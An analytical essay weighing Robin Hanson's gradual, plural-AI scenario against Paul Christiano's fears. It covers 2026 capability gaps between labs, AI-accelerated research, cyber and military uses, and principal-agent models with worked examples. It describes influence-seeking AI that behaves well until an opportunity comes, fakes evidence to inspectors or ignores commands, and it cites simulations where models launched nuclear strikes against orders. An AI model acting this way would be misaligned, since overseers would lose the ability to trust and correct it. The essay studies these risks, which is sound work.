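The hopeful comparison with firms and the gloomy one with gorillas differ mainly in two ways. People create firms for their own purposes and firms need people to run them, whereas gorillas did not create humans and humans don't need gorillas. In Hanson's scenario, people create AI systems that don't need people, so it resembles the firm case in the first respect and the gorilla case in the second. The history of organisations is therefore good evidence that people will try hard to build controllable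 systems, but much weaker evidence that they will keep control once their labour no longer matters.

### Being slow in a fast world

Hanson conceded that humans would face one serious disadvantage. If wars and revolutions come more often in a faster economy, people who don't speed up with it face more risk in each year they experience, unless they "ally with sped-up protectors".

Hanson estimated that the economy currently doubles about every fifteen years, and he thought it could come to double every month, which is about 180 times as fast. If upheavals sped up by the same factor, the kind that now happens once a century would happen about every seven months. Someone with forty years left to live could expect about seventy of them.

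Hanson wrote that if humans can share the AIs' legal and political systems, they can hope to be "at least modestly protected in the short run". If that short run is measured in economic change, it might be very short for a human. At today's pace the economy takes thirty years to double twice, but if it doubled every month, it would take two months.

With ems excluded, AI systems are the only fast allies. Hanson expected people to try to use advanced software as an ally, and to copy the methods it discovers for controlling other software. People would then depend for protection on the same kind of system they were trying to control. This could still work, since people often rely on lawyers and doctors whose work they can't judge. But Hanson's argument then requires AI allies to be trustworthy.

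The Spanish conquest also has lessons about powerful allies, though writers interpret them differently. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later betrayed their local allies and took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Spanish gave their allies substantial long-term benefits, and that AIs might likewise keep promises when it suits them. Both accounts could be right, since an ally can be better off than its defeated neighbours and still lose its independence.

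### What the remaining premises depend on

Premise 4, that failures mostly hurt those who rely on the failed system, fits a case where one firm's AI manager ruins that firm's investors. But if most firms use versions of the same few models, one flaw could affect many of them at once. It is then unclear whether AI systems would catch each other's failures or fail together.

Under premise 5, AIs have a reason to keep law and property because they need protection from one another. They might still stop protecting people who had become too weak to enforce their claims. Under premise 6, agency costs are mostly waste, so people just pay more. But if some of what people lose builds up as money or power for AI systems, their losses could grow until they could no longer get what they wanted.

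All six premises also assume that AI develops gradually, in many organisations and mostly in peace. By late 2026, there was much more evidence about this than Hanson had in 2017.

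## Whether AI development is gradual, plural and peaceful

The world of late 2026 does not yet meet Hanson's first condition, that software does almost all jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The evidence of 2026 can therefore show whether many developers are moving toward Hanson's world together, in small steps and mostly for trade, but not whether they will keep doing so once software runs the economy.

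### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a convenient way to measure the gaps in capability. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, so people can still compare models when the older tests have become too easy for the best ones.

The lead on this index has changed hands several times in 2026, usually by very little. In June, as the news site ProPakistani reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic had not led since 2024. OpenAI retook the lead in September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, though Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering. Then in November Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and within about a week OpenAI's GPT-6.2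 Astra had roughly tied it. (The same newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points above Lee's figure, so scores from different months are only roughly comparable.)

According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a one-point gain takes a little under four weeks, so OpenAI's two-point lead in September was equivalent to about seven weeks of progress.

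Other rankings give a similar picture. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index, behind Fable 5.2. It also notes that Google is releasing models increasingly often, most recently Gemini 4 Neon, a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon. On a third benchmark, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering. The top model varies by test, so no developer is far ahead.

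Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Lags at release have varied a lot, with no obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

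Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also finds that open models trail closed ones by about four months, but it uses a different measure. It compares the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete in half of attempts. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, so the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open model could.

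All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008. Public gaps of weeks are good evidence that the leading companies are close, but private leads, which matter most for foom, could be longer.

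### Whether copies count as many systems

Only a few companies are at the front of AI development, with several more close behind, but the number of running copies is enormous. Stewart's October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. This upper bound assumes the agents run on cheap models. The best models cost much more to run. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index.

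Suppose a million small businesses each use a copy of the same model as a bookkeeper. The copies have different employers, accounts and instructions. If one of them cheats a supplier, the others gain nothing. For the division of labour that Hanson described, they are a million separate workers, and their shared training hardly matters.

Copies of one model look much more like a single system if we ask who can change them. The developer can retrain the model over a weekend and change how a million AI bookkeepers behave on Monday. No guild or university ever had that much influence over a profession. Product names also make the number of designs look larger than it is. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations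 working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Hanson's non-foom condition is that no one team's system leaps ahead of everyone else's, so the number that matters is how many independent developers there are, not how many copies. Two billion copies of one company's model would break the condition if the company, or the model itself, could direct them all towards one end, while a few hundred million copies from each of six rival companies would satisfy it. In late 2026 there are perhaps half a dozen independent developers near the front. That is enough to meet the condition, but it gives little support to the further idea that AI systems will be as varied as today's firms, particularly as copies of one model may share its faults.

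The number could also fall without any breakthrough. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, by Epoch's count, and fewer organisations can afford each doubling. Hanson's scenario allows for such economies of scale, but a company that wins by paying for the biggest data centre still ends up with the best model.

### How lumpy progress has been

Two industries could each improve their product by 100 units in ten years, one in a thousand steps of 0.1 and the other in one step of 80 and twenty steps of 1. A firm in the first industry that finds ten improvements before anyone else is one unit ahead. In the second industry, the firm that finds the big step first is 80 units ahead until the others find it too. Progress in the second industry is much lumpier, in Hanson's sense.

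*An Outside View of AI Control* allows that innovation may be modestly lumpy within a single industry, but not across a whole sector of the economy. AI was one industry among many in 2017, but if software comes to do nearly all work, lumpy innovation in AI would make innovation lumpy across the whole economy.

AI progress since then has included at least one sizeable jump, in which one family of techniques seems to have almost doubled the pace of the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on an index of AI capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. It loosely links this to the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Growth in the length of task that models can complete also sped up, by 40 per cent, in October 2024.

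Yet it did so for everyone. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was 130 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's measure, and the top companies stayed within weeks of each other. Fable 5.2 also made a large jump in November, beating the previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate, and OpenAI matched it within days. So Hanson was wrong if he meant that no single idea would matter much, but so far he has been right that a big idea doesn't stay with one team for long.

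He also expected rates of change to rise together, and wrote that "we'll need specific reasons to expect specific changes" in how fast one thing moves relative to another. AI that does AI research is such a reason, because it would speed up AI before it sped up farming or house building, and might speed up one company's AI before anyone else's.

### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

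In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on how often its agents succeed without help. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

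How much this speeds up research is a separate question. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and agents' failures took none of her time, agents that did 46 per cent of the work would leave her with 54 per cent, making her about 1.9 times as fast. They would have to do 80 per cent of the work to make her five times as fast. In practice, somebody has to spend time finding failures, and much of research isn't made up of tasks that anyone can hand over. But agents can also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which this calculation leaves out.

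OpenAI warned in September that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity. Popular AI (2026) likewise points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the 3.1 figure counts how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full day to the count.

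Still, there are some signs of a real speed-up. Fable 5.2 beat the earlier trend on Epoch's index, and Linford reports that evaluators found Anthropic's pace had doubled. But one release above trend could be luck, and a doubling at one company is hard to separate from the effect of more chips and staff.

People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, see these signs as its beginning. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its forecasts in November 2026 mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is much less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

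Much of this disagreement is about what limits research. A million automated researchers should remove the limit if it is skilled thinking, but if it is chips for large experiments, they will spend most of their time waiting to use the same ones. OpenAI's figures can't settle this, because they measure how well agents do the tasks, not how scarce the other things research needs have become. Even a 20 per cent chance within about two years is a serious problem for a scenario that assumes it won't happen.

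### What a six-month lead is worth

A steady trend can turn into a decisive lead without any single large discovery. Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of its closest rival and both keep improving at today's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index. The gap between them stays at 7 points.

Now suppose the leader's newest model makes the leader's research five times faster. The rival, still working at the old pace, needs six months to build an equally good model. In that time the leader does as much research as it would previously have done in thirty months. From then on, both work five times faster than before. The rival is still six calendar months behind, but the gap has grown from 7 points to 35.

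Thirty months before December 2026 was June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then topped the index. A company with a thirty-month lead would have something like Fable 5.2 while its nearest competitor had something like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The example assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once and stays fivefold, and that index points rise in proportion to research done. It also assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader, gets the same speed-up as soon as it has an equally good model, and learns nothing from the leader until then. The last assumption matters a great deal. If the leader sells its model, and this makes the rival three times faster from the first day, the rival reaches the leader's starting point in two months. By then the leader has done only ten months' worth of research. If instead the rival never gets any speed-up, the gap keeps widening.

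| What happens to the rival | Lead, in months of research at today's pace | Lead, in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies stay at today's pace | 6 | 7 |
| Leader runs 5 times faster; rival buys access and runs 3 times faster until it catches up with the leader's starting point | 10 | about 12 |
| Leader runs 5 times faster; rival stays at today's pace until it reaches the leader's starting point | 30 | 35 |
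| Leader runs 5 times faster; rival never speeds up | 54 after one year, and growing | 63 |

Hanson's old objection to foom, that better tools should help everyone, predicts the second row. So far that prediction has held, because AI companies earn their money by selling their models soon after they build them. But a company that could make five years of progress in one might find it more profitable to keep the model for its own use, which is roughly the business plan of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company. It might also withhold the model for safety reasons, which would have the same effect on its rivals.

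None of the rows describes foom as Hanson defined it. A lead of 35 points might not let one company beat the rest of the world combined, since its rivals would still have their factories, armies and courts. The speed-up could also fade as the easy improvements run out, or compound, going from fivefold to tenfold. But the example shows that a lag measured in days, like Raschka's, can stay constant while the difference in ability grows fivefold.

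### Attack and defence in software

In 2026, AI has tested Hanson's "mostly peaceful" condition most in computer security, because the same skill at finding flaws can be used to repair or exploit them.

AI has found many software flaws. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, according to the technology site Clubic. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year.

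Repairs have not kept up everywhere. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws that its AI has found. In a count reported by Infosecurity Magazine, developers had marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Reporting a flaw helps because maintainers can then repair it, but users stay exposed until the repair is made and they install it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects defenders to gain the advantage over attackers. His *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) traces insecure software to three causes. Companies earn money from new features but little from fixing bugs, whose cost often falls on someone else. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and monitor their networks overnight. And people fall for tricks, such as a web address with one letter changed. If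 AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs, and a small charity can use AI to do the work of a security team around the clock. In the longer run, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs work as intended.

Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders, so the early years could be worse than the later ones. He also admits that AI systems fall for tricks that people wouldn't, though he thinks people and AI together could be harder to fool than either alone. His opinions are his own, but he has ties to OpenAI, which sells the tools that defenders would use.

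The evidence for his view is mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, but the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has too. On the other hand, Epoch's data, which Stewart's October newsletter links to, showed that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Fable 5. With many more flaws being found, this is what one would expect if defenders were roughly keeping up. However, the data cover only a few months, and victims often discover break-ins late.

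Companies are also trying to give defenders an advantage. *GPT-6 Astra and the race to defend everyone else* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $1 billion to widen cyber defence for essential services when it released its first model with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Anthropic's separate version for vetted organisations has the same purpose. Such restrictions give defenders time. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about three months behind, this suggests that defenders have about three months before attackers can get similar general ability without the safeguards.

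The closer rivals are to the leading AI system, the lower the risk that one system will dominate, but the less time people have to fix problems before a dangerous ability spreads.

Barak is less sure about biology. Biological attacks are very rare because they require materials and equipment as well as knowledge, but human bodies can't be updated like software. He wants governments to use the time gained by restricting models to develop better virus detection, faster vaccines and better protective equipment.

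### AI in the armed forces

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) see this contrast as a difficulty for arms control, since companies may undervalue national interests. The contrast is also the best evidence for Hanson's condition, because most frontier AI work goes into products that people buy for ordinary work.

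But armed forces are adopting the same models. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, and software that automatically assigns tasks to drones. The US military's plan for joint command has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". The plan uses AI mainly in the second, to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the plan's priorities is to integrate the command of nuclear forces.

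Faster decisions leave less time to notice a mistake. In a 2024 experiment that Fujimoto and Benz discuss, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of rival nations in simulated conflicts. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Peaceful moves were more common, but every model escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of twelve newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes in simulation against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't prevent it. The models in these studies are now old, and models may behave differently in a game than in a real conflict. The results are a reason to keep such systems away from launch decisions, but they don't show how likely war is.

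Treaties would help, but AI is hard to inspect. Under one nuclear treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a similar instrument for establishing what a neural network will do.

Fujimoto and Benz also mention a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole dominance through AI. If it worked, the threat of sabotage would be enough to preserve a world of many developers. But peace would then depend on how far ahead the leader was. A government that expected its rival to pull thirty months ahead within the next six months would have a strong reason to act before then, even if both countries had so far used AI almost entirely for trade.

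### How the conditions stand

AI development is plural in late 2026, at least among released models. Several developers are within weeks or months of each other, and no discovery has stayed with one of them for long. If plurality means a wide variety of designs, it is already in doubt, because billions of agents may soon run on a handful of models.

Progress has been gradual enough to fit Hanson's view, with one marked acceleration across the whole field. Whether it stays gradual depends on how much AI speeds up research and whether the fastest company shares its tools, and it is too early to judge either. The gap in ability between the best private and public models would be the most useful thing to track, but outsiders can't see it.

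Peace is the hardest of the three conditions to assess. Production clearly matters more than attack in today's use of AI, and software defenders are under strain but seem to be coping. Yet one war could do more harm than many years of trade do good, so a few peaceful years are weak evidence about the risk. The conditions also depend on each other, since a sudden private lead would end plurality and give rivals a reason to fight. Even if all three hold, it is still unclear what would happen inside the peaceful, crowded economy that Hanson describes, where people hand more and more work to agents whose interests may differ from theirs.

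## Agency costs and the growth of AI influence

People lose something when they delegate work to an agent with different interests, and Hanson and Christiano both expect this to be true of AI. Hanson thinks these losses will remain an ordinary part of getting things done, as they are in firms and governments now. Christiano fears that AI systems will gain some of what people lose, and that the systems' influence will grow until human wishes have little effect on what happens.

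### The automated company

Christiano's early example, from 2016, was a company run by an AI trained by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. At first this could work well for everyone. The company makes widgets more cheaply than its rivals, the shareholders collect the profits, and the law restrains the company. But lobbying, manipulation and extortion can also raise profits, and the AI would get better at those too. Christiano expected such companies to become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Nobody would know how to train another AI to protect the shareholders, because this kind of training needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and there is no formula for what the shareholders really want.

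Christiano also doubted that caution would be enough. If everyone agreed to use only weak, closely supervised AIs, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few violators might soon overtake everyone who complied.

Hanson argued in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* (2017) that in a world without foom, a company with such a capable AI would face rivals, regulators and courts with similar AIs, so it would find contracts and rules about as hard to evade as companies do today. He admitted that you might not trust the company to run your charity, because it might judge badly who was most in need. But you could trust it with your savings, because you could check the returns. Need is harder to measure than returns, and two years later Christiano built a much broader argument on that difference.

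Hanson also thought Christiano was giving AIs an advantage that no organisation has ever had. Large, complex systems usually lose a higher percentage to agency costs and poor coordination, and have more trouble preserving their values. Christiano seemed to expect AIs to escape these problems because they would be very smart. Hanson compared this reasoning to that of medieval scholars who deduced many things about God from his perfection. If Hanson is right, an AI company that tried to expand by taking resources from people would have trouble with its own subordinates. But if those subordinates are also AIs, this would only slow the company down, and its losses would go to other AIs or to waste rather than back to people.

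### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control without any single AI taking over.

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. But you can't use trial and error to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't tell which attempts succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. People already do better at the measurable goals, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

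A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. It can work well until someone pursues it too hard. For example, a police force judged on reported crime might first add patrols, as the public hoped. Once adding patrols no longer reduces reported crime, the easiest way to lower the figure further may be to discourage victims from reporting.

Christiano thinks people will cope for a while by noticing such abuses, choosing better proxies and banning the worst methods. As the economy becomes more complex, this work will become too hard for people, so they will give it to AIs, which will also pursue something easy to measure. People will be getting richer for some time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees things have gone wrong. A country that stopped using the technology would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

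In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report an objection to this from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who notes that since the industrial revolution people have used more and more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is evidence for Hanson's side. But Christiano's account also fits this history, because people could understand most of the abuses in that period well enough to correct them. The two forecasts differ only about what happens once abuses become too hard for people to correct.

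### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's other route to failure involves influence-seeking systems, which tend to increase their own power whatever task they were given. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. A system that sought influence would score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. People therefore can't use the score to tell it apart from a system that simply does what they want.

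*What failure looks like* says that nobody knows how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, but few match what people intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to scheme. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

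If AI systems came to seek influence, that behavior would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Whoever looks for influence-seeking systems also has to understand things those systems don't. Once AIs can outthink people, other AIs will have to do the inspecting, and training may have made some of them influence-seekers as well.

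An influence-seeking system would stay useful for as long as people could easily replace it. Christiano expected the danger to come when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. The danger could also come without any visible disaster, for example if a general issued an order and the automated army ignored it.

This argument is about what training could select for, and it includes no estimate of how likely each step is. It does give a reason why years of good behaviour might be weak evidence that an AI system is trustworthy, since a system waiting for a large enough opportunity to misbehave would also behave well until then.

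### The twelve-year-old monarch

Hanson replied the same year in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), which treats Christiano's fear as a prediction about agency, a subject on which Google Scholar then listed 234,000 papers. He distinguished two kinds of loss, agency rents and agency failure. An agent earns an agency rent when it gets more than the pay needed to hire it, because others can't see everything it knows and does. Agency failure means that the principal gets less of what she wants, whether or not the agent gains.

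Hanson found it plausible that both kinds of loss grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose people lose a tenth of everything their agents could produce. If the agents could produce 100, people keep 90, and if AI raises this to 1,000, people keep 900. They would be worse off than before only if the agents' share and the waste together came to more than 910. Hanson knew of no research that suggested such a jump.

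Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when their actions are hidden, when results depend heavily on luck, when they are hard to replace, and when they can easily coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents are harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses.

Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is not obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspected that the child does better. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different should have to show why.

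Christiano answered in the comments that the usual models also assume a perfectly rational principal. A less intelligent principal is in much the same position as one with less information, and economists agree that missing information causes agency costs. In his version of the story, the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to his own advisers, until he no longer understands what they are doing. Even loyal advisers could end up running the kingdom.

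Hanson replied that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as how hard an agent is working, and that smarter agents don't obviously hide more of this information. He added that economists did have models in which a perfectly rational agent works for a less rational principal, and that these models did not predict huge rents.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked Hanson which models he meant. Hanson sent a link to a general search for papers on principals and agents, and later a narrower search with three papers. Wei Dai found that in all three, either the agent was less rational than the principal or both were equally limited. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson is right that economists haven't found smarter agents to be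 worse, but this is mainly because they have hardly studied cases where the agent is smarter than the principal.

### A worker whom nobody can watch

A standard model shows when an agent gains from being hard to monitor. Ray (2012) derives the general formulas in *Microeconomics 2*. The numbers below are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

A shop owner hires an agent to run a sales campaign, which brings her 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can make an effort, which costs it 3 and raises the probability of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The owner sees only whether the campaign succeeded. She can pay a bonus for success, but pay can never be negative, so she can't fine the agent for failure.

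If she could watch the agent, she would pay it 3 to make the effort and keep 90 − 3 = 87 on average.

Since she can't watch it, the bonus b has to make effort worthwhile. The agent expects 0.9b − 3 if it makes the effort and 0.6b if it doesn't, so it works only if

0.9b − 3 ≥ 0.6b, which means b ≥ 3/(0.9 − 0.6) = 10.

With a bonus of 10, the agent's expected pay is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Its effort costs 3, so it earns a rent of 6. The owner keeps 81, more than the 60 she would get if she paid nothing and the agent made no effort.

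Now suppose the campaign succeeds with probability 0.8 even without effort. Success is then much weaker evidence that the agent worked, so the bonus has to rise to 3/(0.9 − 0.8) = 30. Expected pay would be 27, leaving the owner with 63. She does better to pay nothing, accept that the agent won't work, and keep 80.

| | Bonus needed | What the owner does | Owner keeps | Agent's rent | Value wasted |
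|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can watch the agent | none | pays 3 for effort | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden effort, success without it 0.6 | 10 | pays the bonus | 81 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden effort, success without it 0.8 | 30 | accepts no effort | 80 | 0 | 7 |

The owner loses about the same amount in both hidden-effort cases, but her whole loss goes to the agent when the chance of success without effort is 0.6, and all of it is wasted when the chance is 0.8. People could therefore have high agency costs for centuries without AI systems gaining anything. Hanson's 2017 view that agency costs mostly don't accumulate as someone else's wealth is right only if the world resembles the 0.8 case. Christiano's fear is justified only if enough of the world resembles the 0.6 case.

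Making the agent harder to judge increases its rent only up to a point. The rent grows from 6 to about 13 as the chance of success without effort rises from 0.6, but at a chance of about 0.74 the owner stops paying for effort and the rent drops to zero.

Wei Dai asked why there should be any rent, since competing agents should bid down their pay until no rent was left. In this model, the owner wouldn't want the lower bid. An agent that offered to work for a bonus of 5 would expect to gain 1.5 if it made the effort and 3 if it didn't, so it would take the job and make no effort. The rent exists because pay can't be negative. If the owner could pay 4 for success and charge a fine of 6 for failure, the agent would still have just enough reason to work, and its expected pay would be exactly 3, the cost of its effort. An AI that owns nothing can't pay a fine, so the version without fines may suit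 it better.

Better inspection also reduces the rent. Suppose the owner buys a check that gives a good report with probability 0.8 if the agent worked and 0.2 if it didn't, and she pays the bonus only if the campaign succeeds and the report is good. Both happen with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with effort and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 without it. A bonus of 3/(0.72 − 0.12) = 5 is then enough to induce effort, and the rent falls from 6 to 0.6. The same check also makes effort worth paying for in the case where the campaign succeeds with probability 0.8 without effort. The owner then keeps about 86, before paying for the check.

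But if the agent can fake the evidence, so that the report is good with probability 0.8 whether it worked or not, the rent goes back to 6. Christiano worries that influence-seeking systems will game whatever standard people apply to them, which would make useful checks useless.

### What the models leave out

Rohin Shah pointed out in reply to Hanson that the shop owner can never do worse than she would by paying nothing. A fully rational principal delegates only when it benefits her, so the standard model rules out a disaster by assumption. Modest losses in such models are therefore poor evidence that a less rational principal would be safe.

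Carlier and Davidson give three further reasons for caution. One is that results in this field depend heavily on their assumptions, so we should not expect a single answer to how large AI rents will be. According to the textbook they quote, economists have found very few general results about the best contracts. In the example above, raising one probability from 0.6 to 0.8 removed the rent entirely.

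Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, challenged this assumption in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (Armstrong, 2019), using Hanson's example of a child on a throne. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed and probably killed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson had considered only economics, where institutions are strong enough to punish the worst betrayals, and had left out politics, where institutions are often too weak to do so.

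Hanson replied that a few examples hardly show that agency problems are worse on average when agents are smarter. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a list of deposed children is a biased sample. To learn whether a gap in wisdom is dangerous, we would need to compare how often advisers depose child monarchs and adult ones. This is a fair criticism of the list as evidence about intelligence, but it doesn't affect Armstrong's main point, which is that the modest losses Hanson describes depend on someone being able to punish the agent.

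Another commenter thought Hanson was asking whether capable agents are bad on average, while Christiano's worry was closer to whether at least one powerful AI would turn on people. Smarter agents could improve the average outcome and still make the worst case worse.

Carlier and Davidson are less worried than Armstrong about enforcement. They think contracts could hold while AIs are about as smart as people, or if powerful AIs help enforce the contracts. They also expect people to stop using AIs that they can't hold to an agreement, but this is doubtful if the AIs keep their agreements until people depend on them.

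Finally, most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical climate AI whose owner rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas. She hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, so her contract may reward the AI for causing that reaction. Economists have never shown that such cases can't happen, but Garrett said they pay little attention to them because the conclusion follows so directly.

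Hanson didn't accept this excuse for the literature. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and if this explained a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it. He also noted that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful. His point is reasonable for everyday surprises, which firms have always had to deal with. But economists built their models to explain the agents that exist, so they wouldn't have noticed if the models left out a danger that only a much smarter agent could pose.

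### How ordinary rents could shift influence

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required extremely high rents. He said it didn't. Humans used to be the only superpower, and agency rents would enrich a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He thought AI would probably make people richer too, but he also cared about "our fraction of influence over the future".

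This changes what Hanson and Christiano disagree about. Hanson had read *What failure looks like* as predicting that bad agents would make people far worse off, and he thought a simple shift in relative wealth was a different and very old worry. Carlier and Davidson considered his reading reasonable, given the essay's wording. On Christiano's later account, people become worse off in absolute terms only through conflict, either a war or a race for scarce resources. Agency theory doesn't cover such conflict. For example, economists don't count it as an agency rent if an agent buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer.

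A small calculation shows how ordinary rents could shift influence. Suppose people start with all the wealth, people and AIs earn the same return r on what they own, and people spend nothing. Each year a fraction f of human wealth passes to AIs as rent. Human wealth then grows at the rate r − f, while total wealth grows at the rate r, so after t years the human share is

exp(−f·t).

If f is 2 per cent, people's share halves in about 35 years. With a return of 5 per cent, they would by then be nearly three times as rich as at the start. After a century they would be about 20 times as rich but own less than 14 per cent of everything, even though nobody had broken a contract and no single year had looked like a disaster.

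The calculation leaves out human spending, which would make the share fall faster. A faster economy would do the same, if Hanson is right that rents keep pace with activity. If the economy grew 180 times faster than today, output would double every month and the same halving would take about ten weeks.

The share would fall more slowly if wealth also flowed back to people. For example, a tax that returned 1 per cent of AI wealth to them each year would stop the fall at one third. If agency costs are mostly waste, as in the 0.8 case, f is close to zero and people keep their share, however inefficient the economy is.

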